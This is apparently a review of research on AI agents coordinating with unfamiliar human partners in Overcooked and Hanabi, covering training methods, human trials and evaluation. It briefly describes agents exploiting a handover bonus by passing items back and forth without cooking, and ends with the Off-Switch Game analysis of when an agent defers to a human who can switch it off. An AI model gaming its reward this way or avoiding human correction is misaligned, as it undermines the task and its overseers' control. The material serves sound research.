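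These adjustments are sensible, but they respond only to how competent the partner is. An agent that takes over from a weak partner is not following that partner's plan. The test compared training stages rather than conventions, so it doesn't show whether a CECP agent remembers a partner's habits, such as walking clockwise.

### Choosing which kitchens to practise in

Some random kitchens are more useful for practice than others. In unsupervised environment design, a program chooses training environments to suit the agent, usually favouring those with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Ruhdorfer and colleagues applied this approach to cooking in the *Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*. According to Jha and colleagues, the resulting agents cooperated poorly with new partners in new kitchens, but the generator could produce kitchens where cooperation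 was impossible. That flaw makes the result weak evidence against training in varied kitchens.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that chooses a kitchen and a partner together. The researchers generated 6,000 kitchens and checked that the cooks could reach everything they needed. The partners are frozen copies of the agent from earlier in its training, and each has a list of the kitchens where the agent has scored lowest with it. The program picks the partner whose list contains the lowest score. It then draws either a new kitchen or one from that partner's list, where lower-scoring kitchens are more likely to be drawn.

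Low scores are an imperfect guide to choosing kitchens for training, just as they are to choosing partners. A program that selects kitchens with low scores may choose a sprawling one where the pair already delivers the maximum of three soups over a compact one where it delivers six of a possible 12. Selecting for regret, the gap between the best possible score and the actual one, would favor the compact kitchen.

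In the experiments, however, choosing by low score worked better. With a human proxy in five new kitchens, it outperformed two regret-based methods and self-play in random kitchens. In cross-play, the regret-based methods did worse than even random kitchens. You and colleagues argue that regret suits competitive games and conflicts with the aims of cooperation. Alternatively, the estimates of regret may have been poor. The best possible score is unknown, so these methods estimated regret from how far rewards exceeded the agent's predictions. Chaudhary and colleagues measured regret more directly, by having each partner play with a copy of itself, and found it useful for choosing partners.

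MAESTRO, one of the regret-based methods, also trained with past copies of the agent, yet it did worse in cross-play than self-play training in random kitchens. Adding partners to varied kitchens therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. You et al. acknowledge that an agent's past selves offer few different strategies, unlike CECP's partners, which come from separate runs.

### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

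Varied kitchens and varied partners both put an agent in situations it would otherwise never see. If seeing more situations is all an agent needs to do well in the standard game, a good score there is little evidence that it can coordinate. Gessler and colleagues designed a small game to illustrate this. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two numbered bulbs, one odd and one even, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal.

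Bob doesn't need to agree on a convention with Alice, because he can always work out the answer from the number. Self-play agents still failed with partners from other runs because each Bob had learned only about the buttons his own Alice pressed, not because their conventions clashed. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

The team saw something similar when playing with Carroll and colleagues' published agents in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

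An experiment by Gessler and colleagues shows how much this matters. They started self-play from situations saved in games between separate runs. The table gives the points agents lost when they played with a partner from another run instead of a copy of themselves.

| Kitchen | Loss after ordinary self-play | Loss after training from saved situations |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
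| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |

In the first two kitchens, there was almost no loss to explain. Wider experience removed 87% of the loss in Forced Coordination, but only 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, the two kitchens where cooks can walk round in either direction. The paper's claim that the failures come mostly from unfamiliar situations therefore fits Forced Coordination well and Coordination Ring much less well. Agents in Coordination Ring gained 102 points with new partners, but their scores with their own copies also rose, from 214 to 269, so the difference between the two scores shrank by only 47.

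The experiment also can't fully separate the two explanations. When two cooks meet head-on in the ring, their conventions clash, but they are also in a situation that self-play rarely produces. An agent that starts a training game from that position practices resolving the clash. Some of the improvement that the researchers credit to wider experience may therefore come from learning to deal with conventions.

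### What hidden information adds

In the standard game, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues built *OvercookedV2* to change this. Each cook sees only nearby squares, the recipe changes at random, and in the new kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. The cooks can lose points for delivering the wrong dish.

Two of these kitchens have a button that shows the recipe to the other cook for a small penalty. Agents trained by self-play avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. Two other kitchens have no button, but the cook who knows the recipe can put the first ingredient in the pot and let its partner infer the rest. The table gives average scores with partners from other runs.

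| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play from saved situations | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe button, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Recipe button, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Showing by cooking, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Showing by cooking, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents scored over 150 with their own copies in all four kitchens, so they could do the task, but they could not explain it to a stranger. Starting from saved situations helped most in the simple kitchen where cooks show the recipe by cooking. An onion in the pot means much the same to any partner, so an agent mainly needs to have seen it there. Such experience helped little in the button kitchens, because an agent can't learn from it what a stranger means by an ingredient on the counter.

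FCP did best with the recipe buttons but worst where cooks show the recipe. In the simpler of those two kitchens, it scored only 22 even when paired with a copy of itself, so it may not have learned the task at all. Its low score there is therefore weak evidence about training with varied partners.

The *Overcooked* results for CEC and CECP come from the standard game, where both cooks have all the information. Jha and colleagues also tested CEC in a version of Dual Destination where each agent could see only the squares next to it, and its score fell from over 0.9 to 0.74. But an agent there can still find a green square by walking towards it, whereas a cook in *OvercookedV2* may be able to learn the recipe only from its partner.

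## Trials with human partners

A person who keeps bumping into an agent will usually find a way around it, and may decide never to play with it again. A human proxy doesn't learn during a game or form an opinion of its partner. Many developers of the methods described so far therefore also tested their agents with people, who typically played a series of short games with different agents.

The table compares the trial in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, which introduced Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), with trials by Strouse et al., Liang et al., Jha et al. and Kang et al. A "human-model agent" is a cooperator trained with a cloned human model. The PACE method rewards an agent during training for identifying its partner.

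| Method tested | People | Layouts | Length of each game | Compared with | Score | Preference or rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), 2021 | 114 | The five standard kitchens | 300 steps (1 minute) | Self-play, population play, human-model agent, FCP without early checkpoints | Highest | Preferred to every other agent |
| GAMMA, 2024 | 80 | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter | 1 minute | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, human-model agent | Highest when steered with human data | Steered version rated well in both kitchens |
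| Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), 2025 | 80 | Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring | 200 steps | Self-play, FCP, E3T | Above FCP, below E3T | Rated above FCP and E3T |
| CECP, 2026 | 73 | Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring | 200 steps | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC | Highest | Rated most adaptive and least frustrating |
| State blocking, 2026 | 40 | The five standard kitchens | 1 minute | Self-play, FCP, MEP, E3T, GAMMA, CEC | Highest in all five kitchens | Rated smoothest, with fewest collisions per soup |

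### Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. After a tutorial, each person played 20 one-minute games. They played four games in each kitchen, each with a different kind of agent. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned $0.10 per soup on top of a fixed payment. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 soups, which is between three and four per game.

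People delivered more soups with the FCP agent than with any other (*p* < .001 for each comparison), and in every kitchen it did at least about as well as the others. With people too, a version of FCP trained without the early checkpoints scored much lower (*t* = 14.4). This difference was clearer than the one between FCP and plain self-play (*t* = 12.3), even though it was based on fewer games.

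The preferences were weaker. People clearly preferred FCP to self-play (*p* < .001), but their preference for it over the human-model agent only just reached significance (*p* = .047). In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination kitchens, they sometimes preferred other agents. Both layouts separate the cooks, so neither can block the other. People may therefore have preferred FCP in other kitchens partly because it stayed out of their way.

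The recorded games fit this explanation. The FCP agent moved about 35% of the time, more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck less often. But an agent also moves more if it does more of the work, so movement isn't a pure measure of coordination. In kitchens with two pots, only the FCP agent used both about as evenly as people did.

Participants wanted different things from a partner. One found it most efficient when the agent picked a role, such as filling the pot, and kept to it. Another, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred agents that would accept ingredients handed to them.

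FCP's lead over the human-model agent depends partly on how well the team built that agent. Its cloned models learned from 12,000 steps of human play per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the 2019 trial. More recordings might have produced a stronger agent, but FCP was designed to avoid the need to collect them.

### GAMMA and the value of human recordings

Liang and colleagues tested their agents with people in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, the kitchen that offers both onion and tomato soup. People played with nine agents in random order and rated each one. The table gives the average scores, rounded to whole points. "Direct" cooperators trained with the partners themselves, and "GAMMA" cooperators trained with a generative model of those partners.

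| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP population, steered with human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

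GAMMA raised the average in seven of the eight direct comparisons. One of those gains, with the MEP population in Counter Circuit, could easily be due to chance (*p* = .64). In the eighth comparison, with human recordings in Multi-strategy Counter, the average fell, though not significantly (*p* = .07).

The steered version had the highest average in both kitchens. The paper reports that it beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in the table show leads of only 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter. The 9% lead, over the human-model agent, isn't statistically significant (*p* = .43). Several of the paper's other *p*-values are below 10⁻⁶⁰, which is implausibly small for 80 independent participants and differences of this size. The tests may have treated repeated observations as independent.

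The human-model agent did surprisingly well in Multi-strategy Counter, the more complex kitchen, scoring 85 compared with 64 for the best agent trained directly with a simulated population. In Counter Circuit, it scored 54, below both MEP and CoMeDi. The researchers had slightly less recorded play for Multi-strategy Counter (38 games of about 400 steps) than for Counter Circuit (15 games of about 1,200 steps), so the amount of recorded play doesn't explain the agent's better result there.

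A more likely explanation is that a simulated population can miss an entire strategy that people use, as CoMeDi's partners did when they never learned to cook with tomatoes. A few human games are enough to show a cooperator that strategy. If so, human data should become more useful as tasks allow more strategies, though FCP's success in 2021 seemed to suggest the opposite. But this result comes from small populations in one complex kitchen and needs repeating elsewhere.

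Chaudhary and colleagues also tested GOAT with real people and report that it performed better than earlier methods in *Overcooked*. GOAT searches a generative model for partners the cooperator handles badly, so the result supports using generative models as a source of partners. However, GOAT's model learned from simulated games, so the result doesn't show whether human recordings are useful.

### Agents that had never seen the kitchen

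Jha and colleagues gave their own method a harder task than its main rivals. Their CEC agents had not trained in either of the two kitchens used for the trial, while the main rivals had trained in the same kitchen where they played with people. Forty participants played in Counter Circuit and another 40 in Coordination Ring.

CEC scored significantly higher than FCP (*p* < .001) but lower than E3T, the self-play method whose training partner acts partly at random. People nevertheless rated CEC's coordination more highly. They described CEC as more adaptive, more consistent and less frustrating than the other agents, and it collided with people least often. A version of CEC with some extra training in the test kitchen got significantly better ratings than E3T (*p* < .01).

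Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC scored lower because it adapted to people even when their strategies were poor, and because it moved out of the way when holding its position would have earned more. Another possible explanation is that E3T had more training in the test kitchen. The version of CEC with extra training there also scored below E3T, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it trained in that kitchen for only 100 million steps, compared with E3T's 3 billion.

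The ratings don't show precisely what people liked. Participants answered seven questions about each agent, such as whether it adapted, got in the way or seemed human-like. Their answers had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.87. This statistic measures how closely answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, usually with a maximum of 1. The high value suggests that participants formed one overall impression of an agent and based most of their answers on it. Someone who enjoyed a game may say that the agent adapted to them even if it didn't.

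The team also had people play with self-play and FCP agents in kitchens where those agents had never trained. The agents failed with people as they had in simulation, and participants found them the most frustrating partners.

The trial in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* used the same two kitchens to test CECP. Each of the 73 participants played in one kitchen and had one game with each of six agents. CECP earned significantly more than every other agent, including CEC, although it had trained in neither kitchen. Participants also rated it as the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

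This is good evidence that adding partners to varied kitchens helps with both people and programs, although CECP's prediction task and longer training may explain some of the gain. But the trial left out E3T, the only agent that had scored higher than CEC with people in these kitchens, so it doesn't show whether CECP would have come first there too.

### State blocking and the remaining methods

Kang and colleagues compared state blocking with E3T, GAMMA, FCP and CEC in a test with 40 people. They hid which method each agent used and balanced the order in which people met the agents. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens, both with people and with human proxies. Participants also rated it highest for how smoothly they worked together.

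State blocking had the fewest collisions per soup delivered. This measure partly repeats the score, because pairs that deliver more soups get a lower figure for the same number of collisions. The result would be more informative alongside collisions per minute.

Several other methods have also had some testing with people. The trials differ too much for their results to form a ranking.

| Method | Result with people |
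|---|---|
| Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP) | Higher rewards than earlier methods, and rated the most assistive |
| Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE) | Preferred to earlier methods on several ratings, in a study with 130 people |
| CoMeDi | With 25 people in Coordination Ring, scores above the level of human pairs |
| TALENTS | Better performance than earlier methods in an online study, using a harder version of the game |
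| Partner-aware skill discovery | In short recorded sessions in two kitchens, the agent's skills coincided with recognisable patterns in a person's movement |

### How Fictitious Co-Play went from winner to baseline

FCP was the best agent in the 2021 trial. In 2024, Liang and colleagues found that it was the worst of nine agents in Counter Circuit, where it scored 26 points, or little more than one soup per game. The human-model agent, which FCP had outperformed in 2021, scored twice as many points. CEC outperformed FCP in 2025, as did CECP and state blocking in 2026.

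Even if the newer methods are better, that doesn't explain why FCP fell behind the human-model agent, which uses a method older than FCP. A change of kitchen doesn't fully explain it either, because in 2021 FCP did about as well as the human-model agent or better in every kitchen, including Counter Circuit. Both trials recruited people through Prolific, so a difference in players seems unlikely to have reversed the order, though it can't be ruled out.

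The agents themselves differed much more, because each team trained its own version of FCP. The next table compares two of these versions.

| | FCP in the 2021 trial | FCP in the 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play runs | 32 | 8 |
| Training partners, including checkpoints | 96 | 24 |
| Training steps for the cooperator | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Learning algorithm | V-MPO | PPO |

The smaller population probably accounts for only some of the drop. In simulations by Strouse and colleagues, going from 32 self-play runs to eight lowered FCP's score with a human proxy by only about 14%. That is far too little to explain why FCP went from beating the human-model agent to scoring half as much, unless Counter Circuit is unusually sensitive to population size. Shorter training may have mattered more, since the human-model agent in the 2024 trial trained for 150 million steps, 50% more than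 FCP. The change of learning algorithm could also have contributed, but nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

FCP's standing also varies between the later studies. In simulated games run by Kang and colleagues, FCP agents from separate runs scored higher together than GAMMA agents did in all four of the kitchens that best separated the methods, and they had the highest average of any earlier method in three of them. But in the trial by Liang and colleagues, adding GAMMA to an FCP population more than doubled its score with people in Counter Circuit. The two results don't contradict each other outright, because playing with agents trained by the same method is a different test from playing with people, but they give little reason to treat "FCP" as a fixed standard.

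The evidence for real progress is stronger in other comparisons. Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps, so a lack of training does not explain why FCP lost to CEC. FCP also had the advantage of having trained on the test kitchen. Each GAMMA comparison uses the same population twice, once directly and once through a generative model, so even if the FCP population was weak, GAMMA made better use of it.

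The later trials therefore show that newer methods beat the versions of FCP built by the newer methods' own developers. They don't show whether all of those methods would beat the original 2021 agent, or by how much. To find out, researchers would need to test that agent, or a version that reproduces its results, alongside the newer ones.

### Do simulated tests predict results with people?

Most published comparisons of these methods don't include human players, so it matters whether simulated tests rank agents in the same order as trials with people. The top-ranked agent is often the same in both. FCP, CECP and state blocking each ranked first with a human proxy and then with people.

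This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because researchers use simulated results to decide what to test with people. Strouse and colleagues say such results guided their choice of agents. A method that does badly with a proxy partner rarely gets a human trial, so researchers have few chances to discover that people would have liked it.

In several cases where researchers tested agents with both human proxies and people, the agents ranked differently with each. In Counter Circuit, the steered version of GAMMA matched the human-model agent when paired with a human proxy, but with people it scored 91 and the human-model agent scored 54. The human-model agent had an advantage with the proxy because it had trained with a similar clone, so Liang and colleagues didn't rely on the proxy to judge agents trained with human models.

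Simulated cross-play can also be a poor guide to performance with people. CEC did better than E3T in cross-play across the standard kitchens, but E3T scored higher with people. The two tests covered different sets of kitchens, which may explain part of the reversal. CEC agents may also work particularly well with each other, since they had no clear lead when paired with agents trained by other methods.

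Simulated tests can also show differences that are hard to detect with people. GAMMA generally outperformed its source population when paired with a human proxy, but with people in Counter Circuit, its gain over the MEP population could easily have been due to chance. In the 2019 trial, the human-model agent's lead was also smaller with people than in simulation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make simulated tests more reliable with *ZSC-Eval*, a set of tools for evaluating agents with new partners. They train candidate partners with rewards for different kinds of behaviour, much as HSP does, rather than relying on the usual self-play runs or a single clone. They then select a group that calls for different best responses, so that the test isn't filled with partners that differ only superficially.

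*ZSC-Eval* also takes into account how much each partner makes possible. If *a** is an agent trained specifically to be the best response to partner *b*, the score for agent *a* is based on

S(*a*, *b*) / S(*a**, *b*).

Suppose an agent earns 30 points with a clumsy partner and 100 with a skilled one, while the best responses to these partners earn 40 and 200. The agent has achieved 75% of what was possible with the clumsy partner but only 50% with the skilled one. Averaging the raw scores would hide this difference, and the score with the skilled partner would dominate the average. These percentages are only as accurate as the estimated best responses, which are themselves trained agents and may fall short of the true maximum.

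The researchers compared current methods in *Overcooked* and a football game, then ran an experiment with people to check the benchmark. They report that the benchmark's results were consistent with human evaluation, which makes it a better guide than a test with one cloned model, at least for the methods they compared. But the results could stop matching human evaluation if a new method is designed to do well with partners of this kind, just as a cloned proxy becomes less informative when agents train with a clone.

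The card game Hanabi has much larger collections of recorded human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used one to build the test partners for their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They keep these partners on their own system so that developers can't train with them. They released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that need little data.

This design addresses the problem in the GAMMA study, where an agent could benefit from training with a partner like the proxy. It also lets different teams test their agents under the same conditions, which the *Overcooked* trials don't. But it can't show how the agents would do with people whose conventions are missing from the recordings, or whether people would want to play with the agents again.

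### When people prefer the agent that scores no better

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with two agents without knowing which was which. One had learned through Other-Play, the method that discourages arbitrary conventions by relabelling the game. The other, SmartBot, followed rules written by a person.

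The two agents' scores with people did not differ significantly. But the participants clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it higher on nearly every question, including those about trust, teamwork and how well they understood its play. They generally viewed the trained agent negatively.

Hu and colleagues had found that people scored higher with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent. The results are compatible, because a learned agent can improve on self-play and still be harder to understand than a set of rules. This problem may be especially noticeable in Hanabi, because a hint is useful only if the other player understands why it was given. If an agent's reasons are unclear, its partner can't be sure how to respond, even when the agent's moves are good.

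Scores and people's ratings also diverged in the *Overcooked* trials, though less sharply. In 2021, people preferred the human-model agent to the population-play agent (*p* = .003), despite similar scores. In the GAMMA trial, people rated CoMeDi highly in Counter Circuit, although it scored 57 points and the MEP agent scored 76. In Multi-strategy Counter, adding GAMMA to the human-model agent improved its ratings, but its average score fell. The divergence was clearest with E3T and CEC, where the lower-scoring agent got better ratings.

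Carroll and colleagues warned in 2019 that an agent can earn a high score by doing most of the work itself while the person tries to stay out of its way. The score is based on the number of soups and doesn't measure whether people find the game unpleasant. In comments collected by Liang and colleagues, for example, one participant complained that the human-model agent "did everything by himself" and ignored the onions they had put on the counter.

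Preferences also have weaknesses as evidence. People may favour an agent because they met it after a bad one, a problem researchers reduce by varying the order. They may also favour an agent because it is easy to predict, which is harder to interpret. Predictability helps people coordinate, but an agent that never changes what it does is predictable too. Ratings are therefore better evidence of whether people would want to use an agent than of how it works.

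### What the trials leave out

In the *Overcooked* trials, people usually spent a minute or less with an agent before meeting the next one. Such short trials test first encounters, which are the focus of zero-shot coordination, but somebody who worked with an agent every day would have time to learn its habits. Over an hour, a fault that people barely notice in one minute might become intolerable, and an early misunderstanding might stop mattering.

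Most participants came from online recruitment sites. Jha and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers and note that this may have affected both play and ratings. Many participants were also new to the game. Their results help show whether an agent can cope with beginners, but may not apply to people with years of practice at a task. Several trials also used only one or two of the hardest kitchens, where differences between methods are largest, so they give little evidence of how often those differences would matter elsewhere.

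The researchers usually tested their own method against rival agents they had trained themselves, though they knew their own method best and had more reason to tune it carefully. The trials are also not fully independent of each other, because Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques co-wrote the papers on GAMMA, GOAT, CEC and CECP. The results may still be right, but a trial by an outside team, using agents supplied by their original developers, would be more convincing.

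The hardest problem to remove is that people adapt to the agent. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise around the ring, where a pair delivers ten soups if both cooks go the same way. Half of all people also set off clockwise. The other half block the agent for a fifth of the game before turning round, so their pairs deliver eight soups. The agent then averages nine soups even though it never changes direction.

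An agent that waits to see which way the person goes, then follows, also averages nine soups. The two agents look equally good, although the rigid agent never changes direction. With simulated partners who never turn round, the rigid agent averages five soups and the other averages nine.

Giving people more practice could make the score even more misleading. In a second game, people who remembered the rigid agent's habit would walk clockwise from the start. The rigid agent would then deliver ten soups every time, one more than the agent that waits.

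## Whether the trained agents follow a human's lead

Because people adapt to an agent, a good score with them doesn't show that the agent follows their lead. To find out, researchers have to look at how the agent responds when a person starts something, such as filling a particular pot or leaving an onion on the counter for someone else to use.

### Moving around people and sharing the pots

Strouse and colleagues claimed that Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) prepares agents to follow a person's lead. They searched the recorded games from their trial for behaviour that might explain the scores.

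The FCP agent's freer movement may have little to do with following a human's lead. The human players rarely moved. FCP agents meet partners like that in training and self-play agents don't, so the FCP agent may just have learned to get past a cook who is standing still. This is useful, but it isn't following, because a stationary cook gives no lead to follow.

The evidence from the pots is a little better. In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured how unevenly each player used them, on a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used). The FCP agent scored 0.11, a split of 55.5% to 44.5%, and people scored 0.14, a split of 57% to 43%. The other agents strongly preferred one pot, so a person who started filling the other would often have got no help.

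An agent can use both pots equally without following its partner's choice, though. Suppose half of all people use only the top pot and half use only the bottom one. Over many games, an agent that adds its onions to whichever pot the person has started would use both equally, but so would an agent that picks a pot at random for each onion. A more direct measure would be how often the agent's next onion goes into the pot where the person has just put one.

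### Onions left on the counter

In Counter Circuit, one cook can put an onion on the central counter for the other to pick up, which saves walking around it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) uses handovers like this to measure teamwork separately from the score.

They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it can happen and the facts that it makes true. Putting an onion on the counter makes it true that an onion is on the counter, and picking it up requires that fact. An action by one player (the giver) and a later action by the other (the receiver) are interdependent if

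facts made true by the giver's action ⊆ facts required by the receiver's action,

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right.

Some interdependent actions are pointless, since two cooks could pass the same onion back and forth all day. The researchers therefore call an interdependence constructive only if the object contributes to the goal, as an onion does when it ends up in a soup. In addition, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. The researchers also counted how often a partner offered something, for example by putting an onion on the counter, and how often the agent left the offer unused.

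They tested four agents that had trained with varied partners, using FCP, Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP) and Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE). Each agent first played 50 games in Counter Circuit with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. The agent's part was to pick up the onions, cook them and serve the soup.

| Agent | Average reward | Constructive interdependencies per game | Partner's handovers left unused |
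|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 89% |
| MEP | 43 | 0.83 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The paper reports that COLE would have had 4.4 constructive interdependencies and MEP 6.6 if both cooks had stuck to the plan. It gives MEP's actual figure as 0.83 in its table and 1.83 in its text, both far below 6.6.

The HSP and FCP agents' zero rewards need a different explanation from the other results. An agent that ignored the onions on the counter and fetched its own should still have delivered some soup, but these agents delivered none. Counters covered in onions may have been so unfamiliar that the agents stopped working at all, much as plates on the counters had disrupted the agents that Gessler and colleagues tested. If so, they failed at something more basic than following a human's lead. The COLE and MEP agents are a better test of that, because they made soup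 but left most of the offered onions on the counters.

When COLE played with a copy of itself in Counter Circuit, the pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies, so COLE could take part in handovers. HSP and its copy earned the same 120 points but averaged only 1.8. COLE had evidently learned a way of passing things that worked with itself, but it rarely joined in when an unfamiliar partner started passing onions.

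### The same test with people

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study. Twenty-three of the 36 had no experience with *Overcooked*. The students played in Counter Circuit, where handing items to a partner is optional, and in Forced Coordination, where nobody can make soup without doing so.

| Agent | Reward, Counter Circuit | Constructive interdependencies | Handovers left unused | Reward, Forced Coordination | Constructive interdependencies | Handovers left unused |
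|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, teams with more constructive interdependencies also earned more reward (a correlation of 0.81). This is almost inevitable because every ingredient has to cross the counter there. In Counter Circuit the correlation was only 0.19, so a high score there is very weak evidence that the agent worked with the person rather than independently.

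The percentages of unused handovers probably overstate how often the agents ignored an invitation. A person may put down an onion to free their hands for a dish, or drop one that nobody needs because the pots are full. Even in Forced Coordination, the agents left more than a third of handovers unused. The difference between the two kitchens is a fairer estimate of the problem, although the kitchens differ in other ways. It ranges from 32 percentage points for COLE to 62 for FCP.

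The study also has no human pairs for comparison, and two strangers new to the game might leave many of each other's onions on the counter. The FCP agent may be a weak example of its method. It scored 23 points in Counter Circuit, about the same as the version that came last in Liang and colleagues' trial, so these results may not apply to the FCP agent that did well in 2021.

The number of constructive interdependencies doesn't show who was leading. FCP left 98% of people's handovers unused, yet its teams averaged about one constructive interdependence per game. People were probably picking up things the agent had put down, in which case some of the teamwork counted in the table comes from people following the agent.

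### When ignoring an offer earns more

An agent that walks past an onion on the counter may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Suppose a pair that works together delivers six soups if the partner keeps passing onions. If the partner stops, the agent wastes time waiting at the counter and the pair delivers only two. Working alone delivers four soups either way. If the partner persists with probability *p*, working together delivers on average

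6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* soups.

This is more than four only if *p* is greater than one half.

In training, *p* depends on the partner population. An untrained network might put an onion on the counter by accident and never do it again, and a skilled partner that learned to carry its own onions round the counter won't put any there. If most of the onions on the counter got there by accident, the cooperator does best to ignore them. Biswas and colleagues give the related explanation that agents that can succeed alone tend to settle on doing so before exploring the joint strategy enough to learn that it earns more reward.

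An agent that follows its partner's lead would still change its behavior during the game. Suppose 30% of partners are persistent and put an onion on the counter at every opportunity, while the rest do so half the time and soon give up. After one onion, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the partner is persistent is 46%, and working together is worth 3.8 soups on average. After two onions in a row, the chance is 63% and the value is 4.5 soups. If the agent loses little by waiting for the second onion, it should ignore the first and join in after the second.

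It can be sensible for an agent to ignore a person's first offer, and perhaps the second if the person is a beginner who seldom repeats an offer. It is much harder to justify ignoring most of the onions from a scripted cook that does nothing but offer them all game. An agent that does so either isn't updating its expectations or never trained with a persistent partner.

Biswas and colleagues tried adding handovers to the reward:

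training reward = task reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive interdependencies.

FCP, MEP and HSP agents learned to produce more constructive interdependencies over five million training steps, while their task reward stayed about the same. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the results are learning curves from simulation.

Rewarding agents for handovers can make them worse at the task. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) gave agents a bonus whenever one cook put something down and another soon picked it up. In a three-cook kitchen called Pipeline, the average reward was 48, compared with 105 for the same training without the bonus. In a three-cook version of Asymmetric Advantages, it was 108 compared with 177. Some teams had learned to exchange items repeatedly for the bonus without making progress on a soup. Biswas and colleagues' definition includes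 a rule against loops that prevents this particular exploit, which may be why their agents' task reward held up.

Even a well-designed bonus rewards teamwork in general, whether or not the person the agent is working with wants to pass onions. The agent might therefore keep leaving onions on the counter for someone who would rather work alone.

### A partner who wants something else

Because the designers fix the reward in advance, an agent may do better by ignoring what its partner wants. Suppose a person prefers tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. The pair can deliver four tomato soups if the agent helps, or five onion soups if the agent ignores the person and cooks alone. An agent rewarded equally for every soup should cook alone. If it sees the person holding a tomato, it can use that to predict where they will go next, but not to change its estimate of which soup is worth making.

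Training with HSP's partners doesn't change this, because the cooperator still earns only the ordinary reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP doesn't guarantee that an agent will act in line with its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare. They also warn that an agent might help a partner who wants to harm somebody.

Deference makes more sense if the agent is unsure what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human. It doesn't know *U*, but its goal is to do what is best for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

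Δ = the average of π(*U*) × *U* − the larger of the average of *U* and 0,

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the robot act when the action is worth *U*. The first part is the value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do without asking.

In a kitchen example, an agent is about to put a tomato in the pot. It estimates a 60% chance that the person wants this, which would make the action worth 10, and a 40% chance that it would ruin their soup, which would make it worth −10. The table gives the average value of each choice with three kinds of person.

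| What the agent does | The person always decides correctly | The person decides wrongly one time in ten | The person agrees 60% of the time, whatever they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the tomato without asking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the person to decide | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |

By its own estimate, the agent should add the tomato. It still does better to let the person decide, because a refusal is good evidence that adding the tomato would be a mistake. With these numbers, letting the person decide is worthwhile as long as they are wrong less than 40% of the time.

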